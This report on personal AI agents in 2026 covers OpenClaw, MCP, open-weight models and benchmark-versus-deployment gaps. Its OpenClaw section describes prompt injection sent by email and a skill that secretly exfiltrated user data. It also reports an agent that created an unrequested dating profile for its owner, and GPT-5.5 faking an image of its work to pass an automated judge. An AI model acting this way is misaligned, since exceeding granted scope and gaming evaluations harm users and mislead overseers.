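OpenClaw, the personal agent that attracted the most attention in early 2026, came from an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, rather than a large company. He published it in November 2025 as Warelay. He renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in January, after an earlier assistant that he had named in homage to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic complained about its trademark, so on 27 January he changed the name to Moltbot, which kept the lobster theme. Three days later he changed it to OpenClaw because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot.

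OpenClaw is an open-source agent harness that people run on their own machines. It usually calls an outside model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's, so much of what the agent reads goes to a model provider.

Suppose a woman has installed it on an old laptop and connected it to her email, calendar and WhatsApp. At seven in the morning a timer starts the agent, with a standing instruction to look for anything urgent. It finds an email from the dental clinic cancelling her Friday appointment. It books a new slot on Tuesday morning and sends her a WhatsApp message to tell her. She has typed nothing. Four parts of the software made this possible:

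- **Messaging apps.** She talks to the agent in an app she already uses. Foroudian, in *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*, lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams among the choices.
- **Stored memory.** The agent keeps notes between conversations, in this case that she prefers mornings.
- **Skills.** A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, such as using the clinic's booking page. Users can write their own or install other people's.
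- **Scheduled wake-ups.** An ordinary chatbot waits for a prompt. Here the timer supplies one, so the agent can act when nobody has asked it to.

These parts are technically unremarkable. The timer, for example, is a very simple program that sends a model the same instruction every half hour. But together they free the user from having to think of every task, because OpenClaw looks for tasks itself. People who tried ChatGPT agent had to think of a task and then open the product, and many couldn't think of one.

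By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither count measures how many people run the agent. The software runs on people's own computers, so no company has complete usage records like those Anthropic has for Claude Code, and the number of regular users is unknown. Small businesses and freelancers reportedly use it to research possible customers and check their websites.

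OpenClaw spread quickly in China, where developers adapted it to DeepSeek's models and to local messaging apps. Tencent and the AI company Z.ai announced services based on it. In March the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaked or deleted data. Around the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. American companies were also divided. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

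Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project, which is still active. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes its simpler installation and changes to memory, skills and automations. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October. In a November interview cited in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, discussed winning over large businesses. Many companies have since launched their own always-on assistants, but this doesn't establish whether open-source tools sped up adoption overall.

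### OpenClaw's security problems

An assistant that can read email, send messages and run programs is useful because of that access, but an attacker who takes control of it gets the same access. Security researchers found that some owners had set up their agents so carelessly that strangers could reach them over the internet. The researchers also found that the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, and attackers could easily deliver instructions by email to an agent that read every incoming message.

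Skills were another weakness, because anyone could publish one and nobody vetted them adequately. Cisco's security team tested a skill from an outside developer and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. Malicious apps pose a similar problem, but a skill can do harm through plain written instructions as well as through code.

Some problems involved no attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do and connect to websites for agents. He later discovered that it had made a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. He had not explicitly told it to do this, but the permission he had given was broad enough to cover it. He also felt that the profile misrepresented him.

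One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line should not run it. Version 2.0 made the software easier for such people to install, but at its release it still did not isolate untrusted code by default, and it stored passwords and access keys unencrypted. Products such as dots avoid some of these risks by running on the provider's computers and asking before sensitive actions, but users have to trust the provider instead.

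### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook is an internet forum where, in principle, people may read but only AI agents may post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw. Once an owner registers an agent, it checks the site about every half hour and can post or reply. Agents discussed philosophy, religion and forming a union, and screenshots of their posts spread widely.

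People disagree about how much of this the agents did by themselves. Some journalists concluded that people had prompted many of the posts, and a Wired reporter posted on the site directly by copying the commands that agents use. The posts also read as one would expect from models trained on a lot of social media and science fiction. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

Moltbook's membership figures show how counts of agents can mislead. In February the security company Wiz found that a mistake in the site's code had left its database open. The records listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents each. The typical owner probably had far fewer, since one person could easily register thousands with a short script. The total also included agents that never posted.

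By early June the site reported 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 (7%) of them linked to a verified person. The number of verified owners may be lower, because one person can have several agents. At 88 agents per person, about 15 million people would be enough to meet IDC's forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028.

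## What open-source tools have added

OpenClaw is one of many free, open-source agents. Anyone may read, run, change and share the code of open-source software under its licence. Such software now covers most parts of an agent, including the connections to tools and the harness that runs the loop, and there are also complete open-source agents for jobs such as coding. The model can be open in a looser sense. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, publish the trained parameters so others can run the model on their own computers, but usually don't publish the training data.

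These tools have made agents cheaper to build and run. They may also have led more organisations to rely on agents, but that is much less certain, partly because builders freely mix open and closed parts. For example, OpenClaw often runs on a closed model, while ChatGPT, a closed product, uses an open standard to access its users' calendars and files.

### Connecting agents to tools

An agent that moves a dental appointment needs access to email, a calendar and a browser. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections.

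*MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of security risks in MCP, describes how a connection works. The AI application contacts an MCP server, a small program written for a particular tool, such as a calendar. The server returns a list of the actions it offers, each with a name and a description in ordinary language, and the application adds the list to the model's input. The agent loop then runs as usual, and the server carries out each action the model requests. Because the model only has to read the descriptions, it can use a server written after it was trained.

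If 10 applications each need to work with 20 tools, building a separate connector for every pair could take up to 200 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of 30 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would take one more implementation, compared with up to 20 more connectors without MCP.

The saving depends on developers sharing their implementations. A clinic that connects one agent to three of its own tools would write three connectors without MCP and four implementations with it (one for the agent and one for each tool), so it gains only if somebody else has already written some of them. Shared implementations are often available, and using one can save months. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. They included an unofficial Google Calendar server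 that appeared on 5 December 2024, within weeks of MCP's release. Anthropic and OpenAI did not add ready-made calendar tools to their own products until April and August 2025, respectively.

Competitors might hesitate to depend on a standard that Anthropic controlled. In December 2025 the company gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Large companies still have considerable influence. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. More than 2,500 people had contributed to MCP by its second anniversary, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* by Soria Parra and Delimarsky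 (2026), two of its lead maintainers.

A new version in July 2026 made servers easier to run for large numbers of users. Previously, some servers had to store information from earlier requests, so a company had to send each user's later requests to the same machine or share that information among all its machines. Each request now includes everything needed to process it, so any free machine can respond.

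MCP has grown very fast on every measure, but the measures count different things. In November 2026 Anthropic said that programmers' kits for building MCP into software had passed 700 million downloads a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). Many of these downloads involve no new user. If a company's test system rebuilds a program 50 times a day and fetches the kit each time, that program adds 1,500 downloads a month, even if nobody uses it.

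The servers are installed much less often. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) reports 99 million installs over the 30 days to early December, 65% of them for ten servers. The site could measure installs for only 24,806 of the 78,140 servers it lists. The number of servers available is an even worse guide to use. Stein began with 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects with no stars, and entries that weren't working servers with clearly described tools.

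Records of actual calls are the best evidence of use. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls through MCP as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Without the January number, we can't tell whether these calls are more than a small part of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI was also changing how its users found connected tools, which would have raised the number of calls whichever standard the tools used.

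### Frameworks and open coding agents

Frameworks save developers from writing an agent's loop, memory and error handling. LangGraph, for example, lets a developer lay out the work as a diagram of steps and saves progress after each step, so an agent can stop for a person's approval and resume later. CrewAI divides a job among several agents with different roles. OpenHands is a complete coding agent that a company can run on its own servers with a model of its choice.

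Such projects often advertise their GitHub stars, which measure use no better here than they do for OpenClaw. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has better evidence because it can see which code libraries its customers' services depend on. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that the share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026, with similar growth among start-ups and large companies. However, a service may include a framework that it barely uses, and the count covers a few commercial products. Datadog's customers also use cloud services more than companies in general do.

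Builders disagree about how much frameworks help. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 61% of deployed agents used one. But 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed had written their own harness. Some needed closer links to their company's systems than a framework allowed, some worked under security rules that banned certain outside libraries, and some found the basic loop easy to write. Two teams had moved from frameworks such as CrewAI to their own code for production. A framework may still have helped such teams build a trial faster, even if none of its code remains in the finished agent.

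Coding agents are reducing how much developers save by using free code. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A developer whose coding agent can write a connector or a simple harness in an afternoon gains less from downloading one, although someone will have to maintain the new code.

These servers also give a rough measure of how much people use open coding agents. Among the servers that showed signs of AI help, 69% had used Claude Code, and another 24% had used Cursor, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI's tools. All other agents, open or closed, accounted for the remaining 7%. The method detects agents more easily if they sign their work, so it may miss some use of OpenHands and similar projects. Even so, people who publish free tools for agents seem to write them mostly with commercial agents.

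### Open-weight models

A company that wants a closed model has to accept its developer's terms. Many hosting firms can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which matters if it isn't allowed to send its data elsewhere.

Price matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents use far more tokens. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, classifies its customers' access keys as "agentic" or "human" by signals such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human one. The price paid on agentic keys fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in the week of November 9. At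 those prices, a job of 100 requests of that size would have cost about $8.60 in January and about $1 in November.

Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Aschenbrenner's prediction that open-source models would fade has proved badly wrong on this platform. Agentic keys sent 79% of the tokens in November, so more than half of all tokens must have come from agents running on open-weight models. In 2025 these models were used mostly for purposes other than agents. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same platform, found that roleplay accounted for about 52% of open models' tokens and programming for 15% to 20%.

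OpenRouter's figures cover only its own customers, who probably care more about price than most, since the platform makes it easy to compare models and switch. The figures exclude, for example, a bank's use of OpenAI under a direct contract and a company's use of Qwen on its own machines. A few popular models or apps can also move the totals. In one week of October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). OpenClaw is first in OpenRouter's list of apps, but the list includes only apps that agree to tracking.

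Closed models still receive about 74% of the money that customers spend on OpenRouter. If they process 22% of the tokens, they earn roughly ten times as much per token as open-weight models do. Customers who pay that much more presumably think the closed model is better for the job, so token counts overstate the importance of open models. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue.

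### Did open source speed up deployment?

The argument that it did has three premises:

1. Open tools lowered the cost of trying agents.
2. More people tried agents because of the lower cost.
3. Enough of those trials became lasting use.

There is good evidence that costs fell, but open source explains only part of the drop. The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the drop to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026), a Chinese news report. Another 33% came from reusing stored input, and 16% came from input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, making up a larger share of the total.

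This breakdown may understate the effect of open models, because competition from DeepSeek can also lead closed developers to cut their prices. Mozilla gives open models much more credit. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and that Mozilla attributes this largely to open-weight releases. Better chips and more efficient methods would also have lowered the price, so it is hard to verify how much of the drop was due to open models.

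The evidence that lower costs led more people to try agents is weaker. On OpenRouter, agents began using more tokens than people in the week of February 2, 2026. OpenRouter says that only a few laboratories then had models that could work well with so much autonomy, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. The growth of agents therefore began mainly with closed models.

Open-weight models then accounted for most of the growth on OpenRouter, where the weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year. Based on the shares above, open-weight models' tokens grew more than 100-fold and closed models' about 15-fold. Agents would evidently have spread on this platform without open models, though perhaps more slowly. The rise in tokens also does not necessarily mean there were more users.

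More direct evidence comes from a May 2026 survey in which Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications which models they used. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 29% used only open models, 21% only closed ones and 50% both. The developers who used only open models are the most likely to have needed them to add AI, but some would have paid for a closed model if no open one had been available. Some of those who used both may also have started with a free model and added a paid one later.

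The survey also asked how far the developers had got.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Of those users, share with a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Of those users, share in production | 51% | 63% |
| Share of all developers in production (calculated) | 40% | 45% |
| Of professional users at the largest companies, share in production | At most 57% | 73% |

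Developers who tried open models were less likely to keep using them, though two in five of all the developers had one in production. Users of open models seldom complained about performance. They more often mentioned the difficulty of deploying and scaling the models, keeping them up to date, and managing the machines and their cost. Open models are free to start using, but their users take on this later work and expense, which a closed provider handles for its customers.

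SlashData argues that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle to putting an open model into production, because large companies were hardly more likely than small ones to do it. Large companies may have had less reason to get that far, since they could afford a closed model.

Deployment can speed up even as the success rate falls. Suppose 100 firms try closed agents and 63 keep them. If another 50 firms then try agents because free tools are available, and 20 of those keep them, the success rate falls from 63% to 55%, but 20 more firms have agents. The survey can't show whether this happened, because its questions covered AI features in general and it didn't follow the same developers over time. There are some signs of lasting use on OpenRouter, where use of strong open models released in 2025 usually persisted after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as real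 production use.

### The most valuable agents run on closed models

Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models. The other three used open models for reasons such as a workload that would have made a closed model too expensive, or rules against sharing sensitive data. One of these teams had adapted an open model to maintain computer systems and ran it on chips its company already owned. Teams that chose the most powerful models said that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the medical staff and senior engineers whose time the agents saved.

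The leading coding agents also tend to run on closed models. Claude Code does, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that Claude received more than 60% of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming for most of the period they studied in 2025. Closed models were still well ahead on hard agent tasks in mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%, according to Carey.

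This is strong evidence that open-weight models did not start the spread of agents in companies or in programming. It is weaker evidence about the present, because Pan and colleagues finished their interviews in November 2025, before open-weight models accounted for most of OpenRouter's traffic. A team picking a model today would have much better open models to choose from.

Defenders of open source can also reply that closed products owe a great deal to open projects. ChatGPT now connects to tools through MCP, so a paying user may have benefited from MCP without having heard of it. A volunteer's calendar server came before the official ones, and OpenClaw came before many of the always-on assistants that companies now sell.

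The reply is convincing for standards but less so for open source as a whole. Open-source tools may have come first without causing what followed, since connecting an assistant to a calendar is a fairly obvious idea. The companies that sell closed models also made some of the most important open parts. Anthropic created MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file of instructions for coding agents, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began. Businesses such as PayPal, Stripe, Google and GitHub publish many of the popular MCP servers. These official servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein could trace. Much of the benefit came from commercial rivals agreeing on a common standard, and they might have done so without volunteers or open-weight models.

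### More users, more autonomy or wider reach

If open tools have increased the number of people using agents, most of the extra users are probably programmers. Servers for software development and other IT work made up 90% of the downloads that Stein traced. People without technical skills mostly use open-source software through closed products such as ChatGPT.

Open tools have given agents more ways to act, though there is no good evidence that they have led people to give agents more autonomy. According to Stein, tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of MCP downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

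An agent that has a tool for sending money may still need a person's approval for each payment, and users of closed products such as Claude Code, too, can turn approval off. OpenRouter similarly warns that somebody may be closely supervising an API key that it classes as agentic. Cheap tokens could still increase autonomy indirectly, because a developer who pays $1 for an overnight run may be more willing to leave the agent alone, and to throw away a bad result, than one who pays $50.

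The strongest case for open source is that it lets people build agents in more countries. ChatGPT and Claude aren't available in China, but developers there can adapt DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM and run them themselves. SlashData found that 89% of developers in Greater China used open models, ten percentage points above the world average. Closed Chinese models could have met some of this demand, but hosting firms and small developers couldn't have run them on their own machines.

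Chinese developers have also gained customers abroad. In July 2026 Chinese models processed about 58% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, three times the share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. These figures don't measure where most agents run. About half of the MCP downloads with a known location came from the United States and 5% from China, but these records come from a download site that serves mainly Western users.

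Among firms, open models seem to matter most to small ones and to those with unusual needs. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of professional developers who used closed models had them in production, about the same share as among those who used open models. The gap between the two is large only at bigger companies. Hospitals, banks and government offices that must keep data on their own premises may have no practical alternative to an open-weight model, but they make up little of the evidence so far. Only three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used an open model for any reason.

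### How to isolate the effect

Comparing firms that use open tools with firms that don't would be a misleading way to measure what the tools have added. Firms that choose open tools tend to have more programmers, so they would probably adopt agents sooner even without the tools.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit 400 firms that have no agents and give them all the same budget and engineering help. Half could use any tools, while the other half could use only closed models, commercial harnesses and each vendor's own connectors. After a year, the researchers would count how many firms in each half had an agent in production and how many let one act unattended. If 80 firms in the first half and 60 in the second had an agent in production, access to open tools would have raised adoption by ten percentage points. The trial would need to last a year because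 early enthusiasm fades, and counting downloads or first attempts after a month would mostly measure curiosity.

Even this trial would miss part of the effect, because the firms limited to closed products would still pay prices lowered by competition from open-weight models, and those products would still contain ideas from open projects.

Researchers could estimate some of that wider effect from past events. AI applications added support for MCP at different times, and tools gained servers at different times, so researchers with usage records could check whether agents used a calendar or a customer database more once it had a server, compared with similar tools that had no server yet. For models, they could look at the weeks after a major open-weight release. If closed developers then cut their prices and the total number of firms running agents rose faster than before, open source would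 have accelerated deployment. If the total continued its earlier trend while open models' share grew, firms would only have been switching models. Researchers could see part of this in OpenRouter's records, but companies that sell closed models hold most of the data on their own customers.

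## Why deployment trails what models can do

Models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet the typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasts less than a minute, and two-thirds of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for at most ten steps before they needed input. Part of this gap exists because people and organisations limit how they use agents. The rest of the gap is smaller than it looks, because the tests behind the most impressive figures are easier than ordinary work.

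### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the average time experts took when they succeeded. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

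A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and the gap depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its odds of success at that length are one to one. An 80% success rate requires odds of four to one. If the odds double each time the task length halves, they reach four to one after two halvings, at three hours. If they rise by only half each time, the 80% horizon is just over an hour.

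Most work needs a higher success rate than that. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the steeper of the two invented curves, the 99% horizon would be only about seven minutes.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model often succeeds or fails at the same task every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

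### The 2026 estimates

At the start of 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

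The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the results. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

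The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder for models to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

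METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models' judgement was weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also saw improvement here, rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

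### Anthropic's deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy people give it. Its evidence includes two findings described earlier, that Claude Code's longest turns lengthened gradually instead of jumping with each new model and that Anthropic's own staff got better results while intervening less. Anthropic also compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the length of Claude Code turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted more than about 42 minutes.

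Anthropic cautioned that the last two numbers are not directly comparable. The five hours is the time a person would need. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent that worked seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns may therefore already contain tasks close to the limit of what the model could do. Ordinary turns are far shorter, but many requests are for small changes, such as moving a button.

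Failing one of METR's tests also wastes only some computing time, but an agent that fails halfway through changing a clinic's booking system leaves a mess that somebody has to find and clear up. At a 50% success rate, this would happen half the time. A manager who gives the agent only 20-minute tasks may therefore already be giving it as much autonomy as is worthwhile.

The fall in interventions at Anthropic is better evidence, because it comes from real work. It suggests that staff had been supervising more closely than they needed to. But the models improved over the same months, so staff may have intervened less only because the models needed less supervision, and the trend doesn't show how much unnecessary supervision remained at the end. A company could measure this by randomly assigning half its engineers to intervene half as often for a month, then comparing the quality of the two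 groups' finished work. If quality held up, the company would know that the overhang was real and roughly how large it was.

Models can probably handle somewhat more autonomy than users give them. New users of Claude Code approve far more actions by hand than experienced users do, and at least part of that caution is likely due to unfamiliarity with the tool.

### How agents do on a company's own work

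AI companies' internal records suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's November report on its researchers found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Performance varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

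Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal records with the horizons that benchmarks imply. He estimated the horizons of recent models from their scores on a general index of AI capability. On 1 September the best model would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he used estimates for the models that the two companies were measuring.

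The smaller ratios are fairer, but they are still uncertain. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, and some fall in the range that METR considers unreliable. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower an agent's success rate at every task length. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to explain a thirtyfold difference. An agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes could also succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, if its success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer.

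The gap between measured ability and deployment is partly explained by METR's tasks being self-contained, with instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Epoch AI had similar results when it tried six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

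### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that freelancers have already done for money. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. One client wants a model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and another wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

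Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
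| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, up from six at the start. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the July figure as 16.1%. Better models account for only part of the rise. The three newest models also had a stronger harness, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Models released since the summer, such as Fable 5.2, would probably score higher.

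A model's time horizon in software is a poor guide to how well it does other work. Opus 4.6 completed one in 24 of the index's projects, which have a median length of 11.5 hours, though its 50% horizon of about 12 hours in software would suggest nearly half. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, so a time horizon can't describe performance on it. Models fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

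Even these projects are tidier than most jobs, because each comes with a written brief and all its files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

### Tasks in theory and tasks in use

In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic compared what language models could do in each occupation with what people used them for. It based "theoretical" exposure on earlier academic ratings of whether a model, alone or with added software, could at least double the speed of a task. It based "observed" exposure on the work tasks in Claude's usage records, giving more weight to automated use. In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure varied widely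 between occupations, and The Decoder reports that it was above 60% in each of customer service, data entry and market research.

The difference between 94% and 33% overstates how much work AI could do but doesn't yet. A model that halves the time a programmer needs for a task can't necessarily do the task without the programmer. The 33% figure also leaves out everything people do with ChatGPT or Gemini, so actual use is higher. The comparison is still good evidence that people could use AI for many more tasks than they do, but it is weak evidence about how much autonomy they could safely give it.

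### Small errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and must get every step right, its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This may be one reason why many teams keep their agents' runs to ten steps or fewer. The calculation makes two assumptions that aren't quite true: that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

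Agents often recover from errors. The agent that moved the dental appointment got an error, looked up the missing date of birth and tried again. If a check after each step catches nine in ten errors and the agent corrects them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the check catches only half the errors, the chance is 61%.

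How well an agent's work can be checked matters as much as how good the model is, and good checks are scarce outside programming. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened each piece of work as a client would. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although human evaluators had accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its badly made 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

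An agent's errors aren't independent from one attempt to the next. On about two-thirds of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 either succeeded six times in a row or failed six times in a row. With an even chance on every attempt, it would have done so on only about 3% of them. Its failures came largely from particular tasks it could not do, so retrying those would not have helped. But a company that learns which tasks an agent always gets right can give it those and keep the rest.

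Organisations need time to learn whether an agent is reliable, because tests before release don't settle the question. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed organisations that test their agents and AI features before release. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers in the previous 12 months. Because one failure was enough to count, the figure is weak evidence of how often agents fail. It does help explain why managers don't remove the human check on the basis of a good test result alone.

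### How many agents one person can supervise

If people have to check agents' work, the number of people limits the number of useful agents. Anthropic's October study of its own workforce found that agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and spent 80% of session time waiting for a person.

Suppose an agent runs for eight minutes, then needs two minutes of a person's attention before it can run again. Each agent needs two minutes of attention in every ten, so a person who does nothing else can keep at most five agents busy. In practice the number is lower, because several agents will sometimes finish at once and have to wait.

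Adding agents beyond five does not increase the total work done. With 20 agents, the person needs 40 minutes to get round them all. Each agent runs for eight of those minutes and spends the other 32 waiting for an answer or getting one, so it is idle 80% of the time, as agents were at Anthropic. Together, the 20 agents would run for four hours per hour of the person's attention, the same as five would. Anthropic's 80% may have a different cause, since a session left open during a meeting or overnight would also count as waiting.

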